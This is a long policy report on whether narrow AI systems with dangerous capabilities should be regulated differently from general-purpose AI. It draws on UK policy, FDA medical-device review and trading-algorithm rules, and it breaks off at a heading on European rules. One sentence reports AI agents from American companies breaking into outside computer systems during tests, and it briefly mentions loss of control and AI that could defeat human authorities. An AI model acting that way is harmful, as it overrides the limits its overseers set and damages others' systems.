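# Should narrow AI systems with dangerous capabilities be regulated differently from general-purpose AI?

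## What a narrow system is, and why existing regulators might be enough

A narrow AI system performs a limited set of tasks, usually within one field. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, far faster than a laboratory could determine it. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks across fields. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can write letters, translate, summarise reports and fix computer code. "Narrow" refers only to the range of tasks, so a narrow system can still be highly capable or dangerous.

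Early narrow systems, such as software that read medical scans, scored loan applicants or placed trades, came under the laws that already governed medicine, lending and markets. General-purpose models arrived later without an obvious regulator, and much recent AI legislation responds to them. Narrow systems that can do great harm, such as a model that designs proteins, fit neither approach neatly. Existing regulators may be able to handle them. If not, lawmakers could extend the rules for general-purpose models to cover them, or write separate ones.

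A dangerous capability is an ability, such as finding unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals, that could contribute to severe harm to many people through misuse or malfunction. This ability is also dual use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, because a hospital's engineers could use it to fix the software and an extortionist could use it to break in. A sector regulator is a public authority with legal powers over one field, such as Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can order an unsafe medical device off the market. A regulator's remit is the products, firms and harms over which it has legal power. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of FLOP, and the total measures the model's training compute, which lawmakers have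 used as a rough sign of how capable the model is likely to be.

### The UK government's claim

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to a public consultation, clearly sets out the view that existing regulators can cope with narrow systems. A white paper of March 2023 had set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them within their own remits, and the government did not put them into statute. The response, which ministers presented to Parliament in February 2024, kept that design. The government promised £10 million for regulators' technical skills, conceding that some had the right expertise and others were "less prepared". It also asked more than a dozen regulators, including the Bank of England and the Office for Nuclear Regulation,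 to publish their plans by the end of April.

In its response, the government sorted advanced AI into three types. Highly capable general-purpose AI means foundation models (models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks) that perform a wide variety of tasks at least as well as today's most advanced models. Highly capable narrow AI means foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally within a field such as biology. The government expects them to usually be superhuman at those tasks. Agentic AI means systems that use tools, which can include narrow models, to complete long tasks with many steps.

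The definition of highly capable narrow AI is stricter than everyday usage. Most people would call a hospital's scan-reading software or a bank's trading algorithm narrow, even if it isn't a foundation model and doesn't outperform people. A large protein model fits the definition much better. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the government's own glossary, which describes a foundation model as adaptable to "a wide range of tasks". This reflects a real ambiguity. A large model trained on biological data may do dozens of different jobs, all within biology, so whether it is narrow or general depends on whether one counts jobs or fields.

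The government held in paragraph 62 that, for the large majority of AI systems, it works better to regulate how people use AI in a specific context than to regulate the technology itself. It reasoned that the risk depends on where and how someone uses the system. For example, an image classifier poses little risk when used in a photo album but serious risk when used in a cancer clinic, which already has a regulator.

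The government then explained, in paragraphs 63 to 65, why general-purpose models are hard to regulate this way. They have too many possible uses to fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and a flaw in one model can appear in many places at once. If a health service and a recruiter both use the same biased model, both will discriminate, and two different authorities will each see only part of the problem. The law also tends to apply to whoever deploys a system, while the people who designed and trained it are often harder to reach and better placed to find the fault.

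The response illustrates the last point with a fictional case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foundation model made abroad and trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, and she brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually place liability on the accountancy firm, sometimes on the toolmaker, and rarely on the foreign developer whose biased data caused the problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that replied to the government, also warned that existing regulators would struggle to reach the relevant actors across a system's life, and that smaller companies could carry an undue share of the burden.

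Only paragraph 67, which is three sentences long, discusses narrow systems. The government included highly capable narrow systems in its framework but said they "may require a different set of interventions if they present potentially dangerous capabilities". It thought existing regulators were more likely to be able to regulate narrow systems effectively than general-purpose ones. It also committed to keep gathering evidence on whether the specialised nature of narrow systems calls for a different approach.

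The judgement is only that narrow systems are easier to regulate than general-purpose models, and they could still be regulated badly. It combines the claim that a system with a limited set of tasks will usually fall inside a single regulator's remit with the claim that this regulator can control the danger, and either could be true without the other. For medical devices, the UK government gave some support for both, noting in a footnote that the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets the MHRA hold manufacturers to account, have unsafe devices removed and, in serious cases, pursue prosecution. But regulators' remits don't always match fields of science. Britain has regulators for medicines and finance, but none for biology as such. The government's own early example of misuse is a drug-discovery model that someone turns to making harmful compounds, which are not medicines.

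In a second box in the response, the government explained that it was focusing on developers of general-purpose systems because they faced the least clear legal responsibilities and presented some of the greatest potential risk. It added that developers of highly capable narrow systems might also need new responsibilities in future, but its sketch of possible legislation left them out. Any binding rules would apply to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, whom the government proposed to identify by two proxies: training compute and tests of capability in particular risk areas. Those tests could in principle also identify a dangerous narrow model, but the government did not propose using them that way.

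Two UK government documents for the international AI summit held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 treated narrow systems differently. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting, included general-purpose AI at the frontier in its scope and, in some cases, "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities". The reason given was that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how far general systems would create risk by using narrow ones as tools. *Frontier AI*, the summit's discussion paper, excluded narrow systems, giving AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 as examples. Officials labelled that paper a basis for discussion, not government policy, so the omission is weak evidence of the government's position. Still, it was the paper that described the risks in detail, and it did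 not systematically discuss the narrow systems within the summit's scope.

### The argument for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defends the government's instinct more fully. Drawing on computer science and law, Wang and colleagues argue that legislators keep using one definition of AI for two technologies that need different handling. They argue that the regulatory tools policymakers built over the past decade were designed around task-specific systems, and that these tools still suit those systems but often fail on general-purpose ones.

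The difference starts with training. A task-specific system, as they describe it, almost always learns from examples with known answers. A lender might collect old loan applications and records of who repaid, then train a system to predict repayment. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision, which means it fills in hidden pieces of its training data, such as words missing from a sentence. In the process, it builds an internal representation that it can later use for tasks nobody trained it to do.

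The loan system is comparatively simple to test. The lender keeps some old applications out of training (a holdout set), uses the finished system to predict their outcomes, and compares the predictions with the record. Wang and colleagues describe such a test as targeted, well scoped, and reproducible. It is targeted because it measures success at the system's one stated objective. It is well scoped because the evaluator knows what sort of inputs the system will meet and can cover them. It is reproducible because a second evaluator with the same data and measure should get the same result. A regulator can therefore demand the test, check it, and use a bad result as grounds for action. The same comparison also reveals differences between groups of applicants.

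A general-purpose model has no comparable target for evaluation. Its developer trained it to predict the next word, but that isn't what customers buy it for. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly related to performance in a real job. A customer can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of new data) or just by wording a request differently. The paper applies this argument to S.B. 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the state's governor, that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The paper argues that assessing the model alone leaves out the users, organisations and safeguards that determine whether harm follows.

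They make a parallel point about the content of rules. Task-specific systems in hiring, credit and housing all help someone make a decision about a person, so legislators can write common requirements on notice, explanation and discrimination that are meaningful in every case. A general-purpose model may write children's stories and draft contracts, which raise almost entirely different concerns. A rule that covers all its uses has to ignore what makes each one risky and rely on technical features, such as the model's size and how much compute went into it. They describe such rules as broad in scope and shallow in substance. Such a rule can miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation while catching a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing.

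Wang and colleagues propose regulating applications and consequences. They warn that producers can avoid rules aimed at a particular technique by switching to another. After European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, seed producers moved to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which the law doesn't cover and which may carry equal or greater risk. Wang and colleagues would accept rules triggered by technical features only as a last resort, where rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs.

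Accountability is also easier to assign for narrow systems. The developer and the customer of a task-specific system often build it together, so both know what it is for and can foresee most of what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn how it is finally used. If a second company fine-tunes the model and someone is injured, a court cannot easily determine whether the original model or the modification caused the injury.

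This argument is persuasive for the loan system, and for the hiring and housing software that the paper mainly addresses, but it depends on the danger lying in the intended task. A lending system does harm by lending badly or unfairly, so a test of its lending finds the harm. Other software finds flaws in computer code and is sold to companies that want to repair their own code. An evaluator can test it as the paper recommends, on a holdout set of programs with known flaws, and it may find 95% of them. That result is targeted, well-scoped and reproducible, but it also measures how useful the software would be to an attacker. Better performance at the intended task therefore makes misuse more dangerous, while a regulator who looks only at intended use (the purpose that a maker states for a product) will record an improvement.

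Harm from a dual-use system is also harder to foresee. The lender can foresee an unfair refusal because the applicant is part of the transaction, but the person who misuses a dual-use system is often someone neither the developer nor the customer has met.

A second difficulty is that some systems fall between the two categories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some self-supervised systems are built for specific tasks, but they leave these out of their contrast between easy-to-regulate and hard-to-regulate systems because policy discussion concentrates on general-purpose ones. Large protein and genome models are systems of this kind, since they learn by self-supervision, as chatbots do, but work within one science. They are also the systems that best match the British definition of highly capable narrow AI.

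The paper also claims that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophic harm that task-specific AI does not, which would settle much of the matter if true. Its examples are the use of AI to create biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems. Loss of control does seem to belong mainly to systems with wide abilities. But one of the routes to biological weapons that the paper describes is the discovery of new and more lethal pathogens, which does not require a general-purpose model. The claim may hold for the predictive systems the paper studied, but it was not tested on biological design models and cannot be applied to them without evidence.

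### Five questions for comparing cases

Whether an existing regulator is enough therefore depends on facts about the particular system and the particular law. Five questions help to sort these facts and compare the cases in the sections that follow. The questions are this report's own framework, which neither the UK government nor Wang and colleagues use.

1. What event brings the system before a regulator? It might be an application to sell a product, a licence to trade, or a training run above a certain size. A researcher who posts a model online free of charge may trigger nothing, in which case a regulator could have ample powers and no occasion to use them.

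2. Who bears the legal duty, and can that party change the system? Count Your Pennies Ltd bore the liability and could do little except stop using the tool. A duty does more good when it falls on someone who can retrain the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

3. Does the remit cover the harm, including deliberate misuse? Much product law asks whether a thing is safe when people use it as the maker intends. A system that works perfectly in the hands of a criminal may satisfy such a law in full.

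4. Can anyone test the danger safely? Checking whether a system predicts loan repayments puts nobody at risk. Checking whether it can design a working pathogen could mean making one, and even the written results might serve as instructions.

5. Can the regulator still act after release? An authority can order a device out of hospitals. It has far less hold over a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

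The answers call for different remedies. Parliament can widen a regulator's remit by amending a statute, and more funding would let the regulator hire testing staff, but neither would retrieve a file that thousands of people have already copied.

### UK policy at the end of 2026

The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate only if existing measures had become inadequate, if it did not trust developers to carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It also wanted to be confident that new rules would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. A Labour government took office that July and promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Some twenty months later, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming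 King's Speech* (2026), complained that neither a bill nor a consultation had appeared. In August 2026 Britain still relied on existing regulators and on voluntary testing of advanced models by the AI Security Institute, a government research body without regulatory powers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said then that binding rules remained possible if the voluntary system stopped giving enough protection.

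The pressure grew that autumn, after AI agents from several American companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body, covering the whole AI supply chain. Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's capability to defeat or sidestep human authorities and so seriously damage national security (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). In principle, a capability test can cover narrow systems as well as general ones, but a protein-design model is very unlikely to have this capability. Bills without government backing, like this one, also seldom become law.

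On 12 October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, among other things. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that many details were unsettled. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that she saw no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

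The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt deployment. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from the AI Security Institute (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The committee introduced frontier AI by contrasting it with conventional tools that perform a specific task, but several of the gaps, such as weak safeguards on irreversible releases, would apply equally to an open-weight biological model.

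On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on control, transparency and independent verification during Britain's presidency in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). No government AI bill had come to light by then, nor any consultation on whether narrow systems need different treatment, the question paragraph 67 had left open. A British developer of a narrow system with dangerous capabilities therefore still answers to whichever existing regulator's remit covers it, as it did in February 2024.

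## Medical AI devices under product approval

Software that diagnoses disease usually has a clear regulator. In Britain it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both have powers over a product before and after it reaches patients. Existing regulators should therefore be better placed to handle narrow AI systems in medicine than in most other fields.

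### One device's route to market

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The maker began by stating the intended use. The software would use photographs from one named model of camera to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It would recommend either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in twelve months. Every phrase in such a statement limits what the maker may claim and determines what the evidence submitted to the FDA has to cover.

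Intended use also helps determine a device's risk class. American law has three classes, from class I (bandages) to class III (pacemakers), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence from the product itself, usually including clinical trials. A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls into class III automatically, even if its risks are modest. Through the De Novo route, the FDA can review such a device, place it in a lower class and set the conditions that later devices of the same type must meet. IDx-DR entered class II this way, and two years later a competitor, EyeArt, obtained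 510(k) clearance using IDx-DR as the predicate.

As evidence, the maker ran a trial with 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and expert graders independently judged the same eyes. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). The label lists patients whom clinics should not screen with the software, including pregnant patients and people with persistent loss of vision.

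A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. It must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if the malfunction recurred. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, and a software recall often means correcting the device rather than returning it. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a device that is likely to cause serious harm, the FDA can order a recall.

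Incident reports work better for a broken pump than for a wrong prediction. When retinal screening software misses a case, the clinic sees a normal result. The patient may lose some sight years later, and perhaps nobody will connect the loss to that screening.

Developers also want to retrain their models as new data arrive, but a significant change to a cleared device ordinarily requires a new application. Since December 2022, a US statute has let the FDA approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will build and test each one, and assesses the risks. Suppose the maker of the retinal device wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require the new version to detect at least 85% of cases in a new set of patients. If the new version passes, the maker can release it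 without another application. The plan ordinarily could not cover turning the device into a glaucoma detector, because that would be a new intended use. Such plans let the FDA regulate software that changes, but only where the maker can define a good result in advance.

### How good the evidence is

The FDA updated its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The list then held 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). Radiology accounts for 76% of them (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). A study of the list up to the end of 2025 found that many specialties with heavy clinical workloads barely appear on it (described in AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). Product approval may simply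 suit scans, since hospitals hold large archives of them and experts can grade them.

"FDA-approved" is a loose term for these products, because most came through 510(k) clearance, where the maker has to show equivalence to a predicate and often runs no clinical trial of its own. Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). The summaries for 126 of them reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on data that hospitals had already collected. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues rated high-risk had a prospective study, and 93 of the 130 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. The IDx-DR trial was exceptional by this standard. The summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw, but hospitals choosing a product have little other evidence to use.

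*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Branden Lee and colleagues, found that 60 of the 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. The study can't prove that better trials would have prevented the recalls, but it suggests that the FDA often learns from patients' experience about faults it could have looked for earlier. Still, these devices were recalled, which one can't expect for faulty software outside the regime.

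### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many American hospitals, also supplied them with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The model calculated a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a chosen threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without any FDA review of its performance. Congress had removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA did not settle its interpretation of that exemption until 2022.

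Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They applied it retrospectively to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

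At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. Tuning the threshold would change how many alerts staff receive and how many cases the model misses, but it could not have closed the gap in the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The more serious limitation is that the patients came from one health system, and the model may have performed better elsewhere. But variation between hospitals is a reason to test a model at several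 before hundreds adopt it.

FDA review would have forced Epic to state and defend its performance claims for its sepsis predictor. It is less certain that review would have exposed the predictor's weakness, because many devices have reached the market on retrospective data from a single site. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different sepsis predictor, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route, which shows that a developer could put this kind of product through device review.

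### Which clinical software is exempt

In January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of the 2016 exemption. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the device definition only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. And it must let that professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

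Under the guidance, a small change in what software does can bring it back under review. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and blood tests can avoid review, while one that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours remains a device. A program may summarise a radiologist's written findings, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself. FDA also lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because staff in an emergency have no time to check the reasoning. It cites automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which increases when they are in a hurry.

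The main relaxation concerns software that offers a single recommendation, a feature that could previously count against the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 guidance added conditions that weren't in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

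The exemption relies heavily on clinicians to check the software's suggestions. A developer can meet the fourth condition by describing its data, methods and validation in plain language, but a busy doctor may still accept every suggestion. The FDA would have no application to review, and the maker would not have to report incidents to it.

### Why general chatbots fit badly

A person with chest pain can ask a general chatbot whether to go to hospital. An app sold to patients for that purpose would be a medical device, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals. A chatbot that gives the same patient the same answer can fall outside device law, because the company behind it offers it for almost any purpose. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall within the FDA's purview.

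*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA paper for the agency's digital health advisers, describes why medical products built on foundation models are hard to regulate. Developers of these models generally don't intend them as medical devices, but other companies adapt them for medical work. Even then, the limits of a product's intended use are hard to define if it can respond to almost anything. Without those limits, the FDA struggles to assign a risk class or decide what evidence to ask for.

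MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises a February 2026 workshop where British experts found similar problems, but it does not adopt their conclusions as policy. Participants thought that telling a user "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" might not. They doubted that a disclaimer should decide the product's status and wanted regulators to look at what the product does. They also saw a perverse incentive, because a maker that restricts its regulated tool to validated uses may lose patients to a general chatbot that answers everything.

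In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper suggests judging each function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the scale, and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the chest pain advice less directive.

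Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the way doctors are examined. A product would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety, then show how it performs in more realistic clinical settings. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), some lawyers expect the full approach to require new legislation. The proposals leave the original gap open, since the FDA restated in its discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

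A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics points to an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk with patients, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. Both accounts can be right if the first counts only products whose medical decisions come from the generative model. The clearance also suggests that a developer can get a general model through device review by confining it to a narrow, supervised role.

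### The same device in the European Union

In the EU, the retinal reader would come under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products) must assess it. The AI Act of 2024 classes an AI product as high-risk if device law requires such an assessment. The Act adds duties on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, and the notified body checks compliance with them in the same assessment.

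Amendments in 2026 postponed those additional duties. Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the provisional agreement of May, which set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The agreement fully exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act. For medical devices, it only provides a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where device law already covers similar ground, and the effect of that mechanism depends on further measures from the European Commission. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main regime for medical AI. During the delay, a maker of retinal software must still satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

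### Deliberate misuse

Device regulators focus on a product's stated use but also consider some departures from it. European device law requires makers to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a clinic running the retinal software on photographs from the wrong camera. In the United States, makers of devices that connect to the internet must plan for security flaws and show how they will fix them. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper proposes testing whether users can prompt a generative AI medical product to exceed its role.

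These measures protect patients from a misused or compromised device. They don't generally require a maker to show that its product wouldn't help someone harm people unconnected with the patient's care. That omission hardly matters for a device that reads retinal images, because a criminal would gain little from knowing who has retinopathy.

The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended purpose, which matters more for software that can also be used outside the clinic. The FDA notes that software analysing retinal images to control access to a building isn't a medical device, even though it examines the same part of the body as software that diagnoses eye disease. Similarly, a company can build and sell a program that designs new molecules without applying for device authorisation, as long as it doesn't intend the program for diagnosing or treating patients. The FDA's formal control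 over a resulting drug normally starts when someone applies to test it in people, which a person designing a poison would not do.

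## Trading algorithms under financial regulators

A trading algorithm is software that decides when to buy or sell, in what quantity and at what price. Unlike the maker of a diagnostic device, a firm can start using a new algorithm without a regulator's approval. Regulators in the United States and Europe instead license the firms that send orders to an exchange and hold them responsible for what their software does, whatever the programmer intended. This approach must handle failures that spread, because one firm's faulty algorithm can move prices for everyone else within minutes.

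### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% on the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reconstructs the episode. It is a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures.

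The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were nervous about Greek government debt, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reprints the report's executive summary, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many.

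Trading volume was a poor measure of demand. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but on net they bought only about 200. This heavy trading made the algorithm sell faster, even though few buyers were holding on to the contracts. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

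At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the system does this when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. Stop orders are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. Buyers returned in those five seconds, and the price soon began to rise.

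Individual shares had no common pause of this kind. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had stopped their systems while staff checked whether the prices were real. Some orders could be filled only at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

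The selling algorithm followed its user's instructions. A regulator examining it in advance would have found a common tool, because the danger came from using it in a thin market full of other firms' algorithms. Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini trades on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Together, those traders and similar middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A regulator approving each program separately could not have learned this.

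CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require brief pauses in other markets too. The SEC and the exchanges introduced them for individual shares in 2010. From 2013 they phased in a stricter system, Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band and halts a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band. Pauses can also cause confusion. SEC staff found that on 24 August 2015 the system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

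### Checks before each order

An exchange accepts orders only from its members, and most other traders reach it through a member broker. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, without checking the orders first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended that practice. The SEC proposed this market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November.

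The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3-5*, 2011) requires the broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. If a hedge fund has a $50 million limit and its algorithm has already bought $45 million of shares, the broker's system must refuse an order for another $10 million before it reaches the exchange, regardless of why the algorithm sent it.

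The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these financial limits, so the hedge fund cannot raise its own limit to let a trade through. The broker must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists the registration rule.

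### Knight Capital

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker responsible for roughly 10% of trading in American shares, lost control of its order router. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares and signaled when Power Peg should stop, and it didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

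In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, reusing a software flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count of the shares already bought or sold.

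Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

Knight had missed several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. While the router was still running, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

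Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and gave other firms a stronger reason to improve their controls. The case also exposed a weakness in the rule, because Knight's own compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them adequate, and the SEC found otherwise only after the failure. Still, the rule required the kind of automatic limit that could have stopped the orders, even though nobody had foreseen the bug.

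### The European rules

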